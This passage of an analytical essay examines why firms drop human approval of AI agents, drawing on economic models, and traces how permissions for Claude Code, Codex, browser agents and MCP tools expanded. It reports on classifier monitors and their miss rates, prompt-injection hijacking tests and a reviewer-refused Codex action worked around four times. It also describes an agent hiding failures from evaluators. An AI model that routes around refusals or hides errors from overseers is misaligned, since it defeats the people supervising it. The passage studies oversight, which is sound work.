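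Sampling helps even a firm with a single reviewer. If the reviewer checks one action in ten, the task takes 20 minutes, and dropping the remaining checks only doubles the speed. The firm also keeps much of what it learns from review. A fault that affects one action in 100 has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in the samples from 20 tasks. But nine in ten harmful actions go ahead without review.

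The reviewer can instead read the log afterwards, while the agent starts the next task. The company still pays the reviewer's wages, but the agent doesn't have to wait. This works well for actions that people can undo, like edits to a draft, but badly for a bank transfer. The pressure to remove the last check is therefore strongest where actions depend on one another and nobody can reverse them, which is also where approval in advance is most useful.

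### Automation in bundles

Economists have found related jumps in models of how firms divide work between people and machines. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps. A firm can have a person do a step, have AI do it and a person check the result, or have AI do several consecutive steps and a person check only the last one. The worker repeats such a chain until it succeeds, so the expected time the worker spends on it is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

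In one of their examples, AI completes three steps with probabilities of 95%, 30% and 90%. A person can do the middle step in 6 units of time, while having AI do it and checking each attempt would take almost 12 on average. Considered alone, the step belongs to the person. But checking the end of the chain takes 4 units, so handing over all three steps costs

4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 15.6

units, against 35.4 if the firm assigns each step on its own merits. A person in the middle would break the chain and create another point where work has to stop. So the step at which AI is worst loses its human, and nobody checks it separately.

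As AI improves, it can suddenly become worthwhile for a firm to drop a human check. In a two-step version of the model, the firm uses no AI until quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it starts using AI for the easy step and checking the result. At about 0.92, it hands both steps to AI without checking the hard one, although AI still fails at that step more often than it succeeds. Demirer and colleagues write that firms can automate whole chains "in a single leap rather than step by step".

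Their data fit the idea of chains. They combined records of AI use from Anthropic with descriptions of the order in which people carry out business processes, and found that the steps AI performs are next to each other far more often than expected by chance. AI was also more likely to perform similar steps in workflows where it already performed the neighbouring ones. These tests measure who performs a step, so they are only indirect evidence about who approves it. They also assume in their model that a failed chain only has to be tried again, and that the final check catches every failure. Those assumptions are reasonable when AI writes a report but much too optimistic when an agent sends money.

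*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead assumes that the quality of a finished product is the quality of each task multiplied together. If ten tasks each reach 95% of perfect quality, the product reaches only about 60%. In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines have not taken over. Automating one task leaves more time for the others, which changes how much the firm gains by automating them. Firms may therefore need to automate several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly.

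But the same mechanism can protect the last human check. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans's plain-language account of this work, gives the example of a lawyer who is freed from document review and can take greater care over strategy. Likewise, a reviewer who handles ten requests instead of 100 can spend longer on each and catch more. This raises *r* and makes the remaining approvals more valuable. Spending two minutes on each of ten approvals would bring the fast agent's task to 30 minutes, still almost four times faster than approving everything. Gans expects the value of the remaining human work to rise while people are still necessary, and to become harder to predict once full automation is credible.

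Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They assume that tasks are "weak links", meaning that a lot of one task can't make up for a lack of another. How easily tasks substitute for each other depends on a number *σ*, which they set below 1. If *σ* is one half and there are two equally important tasks, output is

1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*),

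where *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task. This is the approval example in another form. An agent that takes ten actions a minute, with a reviewer who approves one a minute, completes about 0.91 approved actions a minute, or 100 in 110 minutes. An infinitely fast agent would still need 100 minutes. Once the agent is fast, making it faster gains almost nothing, while removing the reviewer gains a great deal.

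Economic growth therefore accelerates slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy instead comes to behave like the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, and only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call these figures preliminary and calibrate their model on earlier technologies. Firms also cannot remove many of the economy's weak links, such as physical work, by changing a permission. Human approval is unusual because a manager can remove it that way in a minute.

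Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may also bring the risks forward, because damaging one link can do great harm. For example, an agent could do serious damage by breaking one part of a payments system, even though it needs every part to work to do its job.

### When checking costs more than the work

The cost of checking may rise relative to the cost of doing the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while checking still depends on human time. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

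*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the quality of the result to become clear, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. The delay is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, and years for an investment in a new company. Experienced reviewers need less time, but checking still gets more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

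A firm automates a task when AI can do it for less than a person's wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than some budget. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". In the simple version of their model, doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks worth automating, until it reaches all of them, but doesn't make checking cheaper. As computing power grows, more tasks therefore fall into this zone, where a firm gains by using agents unchecked and other people bear part of the risk.

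The model calculates the resulting harm by multiplying the amount of agent work, the share of it that nobody reliably checks, and how far the agents depart from what people want. If a firm goes from checking half of the work to 90%, it can run five times as many agents with the same harm. The extra agents a firm can safely use could therefore justify the expense of better checking.

Two developments could undermine that. Reviewers gain experience by doing routine work, so firms that automate junior jobs stop training future reviewers. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Firms may also use AI to check AI. This is cheap, but if both systems miss the same errors, a larger share of work will seem to be checked without safety improving.

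This explains why a firm might stop checking even if no one there is careless, though it is a theory and doesn't measure how often firms do so. The model takes the wage and the checking budget as given, but a firm that has just lost a large sum to an unchecked agent would probably raise its budget. Better logs or tools for undoing actions could also shorten the delay in the formula. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, people try to review AI-written code line by line as the amount outgrows what anyone can audit, and the code often ships anyway.

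### Unreliable agents as bad business

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that firms will be slow to reach this point. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from people adopting those products. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators slow it down.

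In the approval condition, *p* is high for an unreliable agent, and *L* is high for a firm that is liable for its agent's mistakes. Both are reasons to keep approval. A regulator can also require it whatever it costs. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan thought the consequences of errors explained much of why agents were doing well at some jobs and badly at others. In his view, research agents had proved more useful than shopping agents because a poor report wastes some reading time, whereas a poor purchase wastes money.

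Later evidence supports part of this. OpenAI's 2026 pause in the internal use of a new model fits Narayanan's view that capability in tests is separate from reliability in use, though the pause only delayed the model's use. Adoption also lags well behind capability. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that skills overlapping with AI's account for 11.7% of the value of US wages, while skills where adoption is already visible account for 2.2%. They also describe employees who use AI without telling their managers. The 2.2% figure is therefore probably too low, and a firm's official approval rules may not match what its staff do.

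A large gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for can close slowly or all at once. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that adopting AI often requires a firm to reorganise and redesign its processes. This takes time, but a firm that has paid to rebuild its invoicing around agents will probably drop many approvals at once rather than rebuild it again for each one.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts that firms will adopt agents in three stages. Firms first use agents inside existing processes, with people making the same decisions as before. People then spend less time on routine steps and more on judgment and oversight. Finally, firms rebuild their processes around what agents can do, for example by having agents deal directly with other agents. Human approval can shrink gradually until this last stage, when a firm may remove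 it altogether. The paper also predicts that people will accept decisions of similar or even lower quality from agents that save enough money and effort. A firm can then profit from unreliable agents as long as they save more than their mistakes cost.

Cotra's main objection was that Narayanan was describing a different part of the economy from the one she worried about. The most cautious users, in medicine or law, determine how long AI takes to reach every job. But the first serious harm could come from the least cautious users, or from AI companies that use their systems mainly to build better AI. Slow adoption in hospitals would do little to prevent that harm. The objection is strong against the gradual ramp, because an average pace of adoption can hide a few firms that have taken very large steps.

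They also disagreed about how reliability would improve. Cotra suspected that agents lacked one or two general abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and that gaining them might fix many reliability problems at once. *p* would then fall quickly for many tasks, and many firms would reach their break-even points at about the same time. Narayanan thought a long period of improvement was more likely, but accepted that it was not logically necessary.

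He said he would change his mind if a general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. Evidence from inside AI companies that staff were rapidly deferring to AI on matters such as procurement and large sums of money would also change his mind. He agreed with Cotra that companies were heading towards being unable to compete without following AI's advice on strategy, with humans as chief executives "on paper". He expected this shift to take decades, and he was not sure that it would be dangerous.

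### Safer agents with fewer checks

Better reliability can lead to more harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" between very unsafe and very safe AI systems. A developer won't release a system that is likely to cause a catastrophe, because it would suffer too. A very safe system is fine to release. A system in between can be safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for everyone else, who bear most of the risk and receive less of the profit.

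The same thing can happen when a firm drops approval. The accounting firm's older agent made one harmful entry in 400, and the reviewer caught nine in ten of those, so one harmful entry in 4,000 got through. The newer agent makes one harmful entry in 1,000, but the firm no longer checks its work. Four times as many harmful entries now reach the books, even though the agent makes them 60% less often.

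Suppose each of those mistakes costs the firm's clients $6,000, on top of the $600 it costs the firm. Dropping approval for the newer agent then saves the firm 46 cents per entry but costs its clients $5.40. If the firm had to cover its clients' losses, it would keep approval until the agent made fewer than about one harmful entry in 5,900. Because it doesn't have to, it drops approval once the rate falls below one in 540. The valley is the range between those two rates, where dropping approval costs clients more than it saves the firm. Making the firm liable for its clients' losses would close the valley. A much better agent would also solve the problem, but a slightly better one might only move the firm into the valley.

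The firm in this example judges the risk correctly but doesn't bear all of it. People may also trust a system more than it deserves, which Guest and colleagues treat as a separate problem, a "false sense of security". They describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human evaluators as though it had succeeded. An accounting agent that hides its mistakes well would produce the same clean record as one that makes none, so the firm would drop human approval for both.

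Safety methods that work on today's systems can also give people false confidence about later ones. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so badly in public that many people became aware of alignment problems, and it did little harm. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited from Microsoft not suppressing this behaviour with existing methods, which might have failed on more capable systems after people had stopped worrying. They recommend that developers keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a system after release. The equivalent for a firm that has dropped its approvals is to keep enough people who still know how to check the books.

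## How permissions for coding agents expanded

Programmers were the first to use agents at scale, so many of them have already faced the accounting firm's choice. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run code on a programmer's computer, where one wrong command can delete a folder or publish a company's private code. Each company documents what its agent may do without asking, and those documents show when the rules changed.

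### Claude Code

At first, Claude Code asked its user for permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as "purposefully conservative" but says it kept people from starting a large task and walking away.

Before March 2026, users could reduce the number of permission prompts by writing allow rules, each of which lets one type of command run without asking. A rule might cover only a program that formats code, or it might cover every command beginning with "python". The Python rule allows almost everything, because a Python script can do almost anything its user can.

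By October 2025 users could also run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the operating system limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic recommended the sandbox partly to reduce approval fatigue, since an agent with fixed boundaries needs to ask for permission less often. Users could instead start Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, which turned off the prompts.

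The sandbox lets the agent act with more autonomy while restricting what it can access. The skip option gives the agent more autonomy over everything the user's account can reach. Skipping was the most dangerous way to get rid of the prompts but also the easiest, because it takes only a few words. The sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges.

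In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as a middle option, first as a preview for customers on its Team plan. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Claude can read files and edit the project's own files without review, because reading changes nothing and programmers can usually reverse edits. The classifier checks most other actions for any that would destroy data, send it outside, weaken security or interfere with other people's work.

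The classifier also considers whether the user authorised the specific action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine and the deletion would be irreversible. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

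Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that new sessions on individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers still had to choose it. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode was the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. The exceptions included organisations with special settings for health data, and automated runs with nobody present.

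Anthropic also changed what auto mode allows. The original rules blocked Claude from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the official version of the code. By late November, Claude could do so by default if the changes passed the other checks. Anthropic tightened other rules, for example by blocking the use of credentials that belong to the machine rather than the task. These changes came with ordinary software updates, so an agent's permissions could differ from one month to the next even if its user never opened the settings.

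### Codex

OpenAI released the terminal version of Codex on 16 April 2025. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, saw it as OpenAI's version of Claude Code, which was already available. It had three modes. In "Suggest", the default, Codex could read files but needed approval for every edit and command. In "Auto Edit", it could also edit files without approval. In "Full Auto", it could also run commands without approval, inside a sandbox limited to the current folder and with no network access.

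By late August, Codex had a new default mode, which OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) calls "Auto". It let Codex read files, make edits and run commands in the working folder without asking. In April, users had to choose the highest setting to get roughly this much autonomy.

The sandbox remained, however. According to OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, network access is still off by default, and Codex must ask before it uses the network or edits files outside its working folder.

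In April 2026, about a month after Anthropic launched auto mode, OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends requests to leave the sandbox to a separate agent instead of the user. The sandbox's limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Auto-review had therefore reduced 720 interruptions to three, and Codex could now leave its sandbox while its user slept.

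OpenAI both loosened and tightened Codex's permissions in August 2026. One release added a simple option for handing approvals to Auto-review (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Later that month, OpenAI retired the policy under which Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted set, but it also made the sandbox block requests it couldn't evaluate (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*). Around September, OpenAI still advised people to start with "Ask for approval", and users of its desktop app had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it.

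| | Claude Code with nothing changed | Codex with nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A person approves each edit and command | A person approves each edit and command |
| September 2025 | The same | Codex edits and runs commands in the project folder, and a person approves anything beyond it |
| September 2026 | On most plans, a classifier reviews the riskier actions | The same as in 2025 |

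OpenAI removed most approvals a year before Anthropic did, but it kept the agent in a sandbox that limited the harm. An agent with bad dispositions could wreck the project folder, but it couldn't send the contents to anyone without approval. Anthropic kept human approval for longer, then replaced it with a classifier without requiring a sandbox. Anthropic's auto mode can be used with a sandbox, but a user who leaves the sandbox off relies on the classifier to stop actions that Codex's sandbox would block outright. Anthropic's change of default was therefore probably the larger step.

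OpenAI may not keep its boundary for long. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees. They discuss this under the heading "Oversight in the Far Future" and note in a footnote that the far future may begin in late 2026.

### What the February 2026 study measured

Average use of Claude Code changed much more smoothly than its defaults. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on whole Claude Code sessions and on a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not follow whole sessions for those agents.

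The first measure was the length of a turn, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that turns were getting longer partly because experienced users were coming to trust the tool with more ambitious work, and not only because models were more capable.

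The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggested this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people back from their holidays may have replaced hobby projects with narrower tasks for work. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, saw a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. That rebound fits less well with the idea that model releases made little difference.

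Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. A trend among the longest 0.1% of turns may come from a small group of enthusiasts.

The second measure was how people supervise Claude. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

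That is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been bolder from the start. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or a correction, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. A high interruption rate also means little for sessions that run while the user is away.

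Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic considers these pauses an important kind of oversight, though it can't tell whether Claude paused at the right moments.

Of the individual tool calls, 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can often check the result by running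 it, so these results may not carry over to law or medicine.

### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that there is a *deployment overhang*, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main evidence was the smooth growth of the longest turns and data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

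The staff figures are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic released better models during those months, so people may have intervened less because Claude needed less help. In that case, autonomy was keeping up with capability, and the figures are little evidence of a gap between them. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cited this estimate alongside its own findings but said the two aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model runs. Users also have good reason to keep supervising a model that fails at half of such tasks, so some of the apparent gap between what the model can do and what users let it do may be caution.

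If the overhang is real, though, it works against a gradual increase in autonomy, because a user or vendor can close the gap by changing a setting, without the testing that usually accompanies a new model.

### How well people catch dangerous commands

In August 2026 Anthropic justified the new default with evidence that manual approval wasn't protecting people much. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% were bad. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. They seem to exercise more judgment over a whole plan than over one command in a long series, although a plan also contains more to object to.

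A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission checks. By June about half of the active users of the terminal version had written allow rules for shell commands, and many of those rules allowed nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI saw the same habit among its staff. A sizable minority had allowed every command that began with "python", and one settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with no approvals or sandbox. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) calls it "permission laundering" when people tire of approving requests and grant far wider access than the work needs.

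Anthropic then compared people's decisions with the classifier's. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were in a coding study. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so if both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, and 110 would still have got through.

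The testers showed clear approval fatigue. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment, and programmers who could lose their own work would presumably read more closely. But that doesn't easily explain a gap as wide as 13.6% to 89%. The test's bigger weakness is that the dangerous commands were obvious, while real ones often aren't. In earlier tests on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

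Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, severe accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if manual approval works well.

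Outside firms ran further tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models with instructions hidden in material the agent would read. None succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with the checks off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The reviewer made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and about 6% under Auto-review.

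Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because people use its product more when it interrupts them less. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But it also published the 17% miss rate and told users who review every action carefully that switching would arguably make them less safe. It still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that auto mode is safer than manual approval by someone who has stopped reading the prompts.

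### Smooth averages, sudden switches

On average, autonomy in Claude Code grew gradually over the winter of 2025 to 2026. But a gradual average can consist entirely of sudden individual changes. If 100 programmers approve every action, and each day one of them switches to approving none, the share of unapproved work rises by one percentage point a day for 100 days, even though each programmer switches all at once. The February figures on full auto-approval could have come about in much this way, since a session either has it or doesn't. A programmer who turns it on skips the intermediate stages, so she can't learn from them.

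A new default makes many people switch at once. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. By comparison, the longest turns took about three months to almost double. The two figures measure different things, and people who chose auto mode early may have had longer tasks to give it, but this is still a large change for a single setting. Anthropic announced the new default a week in advance. It hasn't said how many people the new default switched to auto mode, but Anthropic's *Claude Code expertise*, which covers October 2025 to April 2026, draws on sessions from about 235,000 people.

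Making auto mode the default mainly affected people who had never touched the setting and were still approving actions by hand. These were mostly not the users who stood to gain the most. Users who had saved a different default were asked at most once whether to switch, so those who had turned the checks off could leave them off. For people who had been approving actions by hand, the case for auto mode depends on how carelessly they had been doing it.

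The change looks more gradual from Anthropic's side. Anthropic offered auto mode as a preview, tested it for about five months, made it the default for individuals and teams, and later extended it to larger customers. It can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, so that new sessions start with manual approval. That is easier than reversing thousands of separate decisions to skip the prompts.

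However, the classifier and Anthropic's own monitoring now do most of the observing, instead of the programmer. She used to see each command, but now mainly sees the ones the classifier blocks. She may also hear less from Claude, because auto mode encourages it to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had counted those pauses as an important kind of oversight.

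## How agents gained tools, accounts and credentials

A coding agent can do much of its work inside one folder, where programmers can usually restore what it breaks. An agent that books trips or answers customers needs a browser, an inbox, a way to pay, and the passwords or tokens to use them. Between 2023 and 2026, agents got all of these. The large AI companies mostly extended access in stages and still required approval for some actions, but independent developers and users often gave agents broader access sooner.

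### Two launches in one week

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which until then could only produce text. Plugins let it search the web, run code, and use outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes tight limits. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, code ran in a sandbox without internet access, and outside services would act only when the user explicitly asked. OpenAI started with a small group from a waiting list and planned to admit more people as it learned from them. Before the launch, its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions.

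The rollout of ChatGPT's first plugins was close to gradual, except for the plugin from Zapier, a service that links thousands of apps to each other. Someone who had connected a mailbox, a calendar and a customer database to Zapier could give ChatGPT access to all three through that one plugin.

A week later, on 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, founder of a small software company called Significant Gravitas, released Auto-GPT, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* Auto-GPT prompted GPT-4 for the next action, carried it out, fed the result back to the model and repeated the process. It ran on the user's computer and could run code there unless the user disabled that category of commands.

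Users of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* could approve commands one at a time or in batches. They could also start it in "continuous mode", which required no approval. In Auto-GPT's *Usage*, the developers marked this mode "NOT recommended" and warned that the AI might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". In the documentation for AutoGPT, as they later spelled it, they also promised more autonomy by default as the project progressed, with consent required only for "select actions".

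GPT-4 was too unreliable to do much with this freedom. But OpenAI's caution about what ChatGPT could access did little to limit GPT-4 elsewhere, because developers who could use the model through OpenAI's programming interface could connect it to almost anything.

### From reading pages to spending money

In October 2024 Anthropic released *computer use*, a test feature that let Claude operate a computer the way a person does, by viewing screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Earlier tools had usually given access to one service each. With computer use, Claude could in principle work with any program that has a visual interface, including programs whose makers had not planned for AI use. Developers could choose whether to follow Anthropic's advice to run it on an isolated virtual machine, keep login details away from it, and have a person confirm purchases and agreements.

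Anthropic kept more control over its own consumer product, a Chrome extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. It released the extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and to all paid plans by December. By default, the extension asked the user before buying or publishing anything.

OpenAI's Operator, which came out in January 2025, used a browser on OpenAI's servers. Users typed in their own passwords and card numbers. Operator asked before placing an order or sending an email, refused to make bank transfers, and required users to watch it on sensitive sites such as webmail. In July 2025 OpenAI launched its successor, ChatGPT agent, which also had a command line and direct connections to services such as Gmail. It still asked before purchases and refused bank transfers. In October OpenAI released Atlas, a browser in which the agent could work on sites where the user was already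 signed in.

Throughout these releases, OpenAI required a person to approve important actions, but a less visible check became weaker. Operator users had to sign in to each new site, so they decided on access one site at a time. In a browser already signed in to their bank, employer and doctor, starting the agent can give it access to all of those accounts at once. Atlas also lets users start the agent signed out, but they have to remember to choose that option.

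Companies began letting agents spend money within limits. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced purchases inside ChatGPT. The user confirmed each purchase, and the payment token worked only for a particular seller and amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced the same month, also covered purchases made while the user was away. The user signed conditions in advance, such as "buy these tickets when they go on sale, for no more than $200". In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched wallets for agents, with spending limits per transaction and per session.

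A limit on total spending matters as much as a limit on each purchase. An agent that may spend up to $200 at a time, with no limit on the total, can spend $10,000 in 50 purchases. A user who signs conditions in advance also gives one approval instead of many, and has to foresee what could go wrong.

Personal agents came next, with almost no built-in steps for increasing autonomy gradually. OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, became popular in January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can read and change files, run commands, control a browser and use any accounts the user connects. In the user's own chats, these tools ran directly on the computer by default, without a sandbox. Users could choose to turn on sandboxing and stricter approval rules.

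OpenClaw had much the same permissions as Auto-GPT had three years earlier, but the models behind it were far more capable, so installing it was a much larger step.

### What autonomy scales leave out

Several researchers have proposed scales for how independent an agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five levels, each named after the user's role. At the first level, the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At the third, the user is a *consultant*, who gives feedback while the agent leads. The user is even less involved at the last two levels, as an *approver* and then an *observer*.

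The essay treats autonomy as a design decision. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from access, giving the example of an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator.

A scale like this helps a developer decide how often to involve the user, but it would miss much of what changed between Operator and Atlas, because the user's role was similar while the agent had access to more. Credentials can also change the user's role without anyone redesigning the agent. In the essay's example, an agent at the third level comes back to the user when it needs sign-in details. If the user stores a permanent token the first time, the agent has one less reason to come back.

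### A common connector

In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. Previously, connecting ten AI applications to 100 services could have required 1,000 separate connectors. With a common standard, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 110.

The connector on the service's side is a small program called an MCP server. It gives the AI application a list of tools, such as "search mail" and "send mail", and describes each one and the information it requires. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, and the application passes the request to the server. The server carries it out, often using a credential the user has supplied, and returns the result. The application may ask the user to approve each request, but the protocol makes it easy to add many tools at once. For example, one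 typed command connects Claude Code to a Microsoft MCP server that controls a web browser.

Anyone can publish an MCP server, so AI companies no longer decide alone which services their models can reach. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of Google Calendar. An unofficial server for it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. A user could therefore have connected an agent to Google Calendar eight months before OpenAI released its version.

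### From reading to acting

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, used these servers to measure what agents can do. He searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, servers that nobody had marked as a favourite, and entries that weren't MCP servers or didn't list their tools, he had 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

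Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, then sorted the tools into three types. *Perception* tools read data, *reasoning* tools analyse it, and *action* tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The model also separated tools for one constrained setting, such as a single company's service, from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a computer.

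To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download figures from two large software registries. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Monthly downloads of all the servers grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

What developers publish differs a good deal from what people download:

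| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose (of any type) | 14% | 45% |

Specialised tools for particular programs drove the rise in action tools at first. Later, tools for controlling browsers and computers gained the most downloads. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved action tools. Tools for reading remained mostly specialised. So agents that can change things increasingly work in settings where nobody has defined in advance what they may change.

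Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, as Stein acknowledges. They record that a person or an automated script installed a server, but not whether an agent called its tools. They also leave out many tools that run on remote servers or are built into chatbots. He suggests the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. About 90% of the downloads were of servers for software development and other IT work, so the figures also reflect programmers' activity more than the public's.

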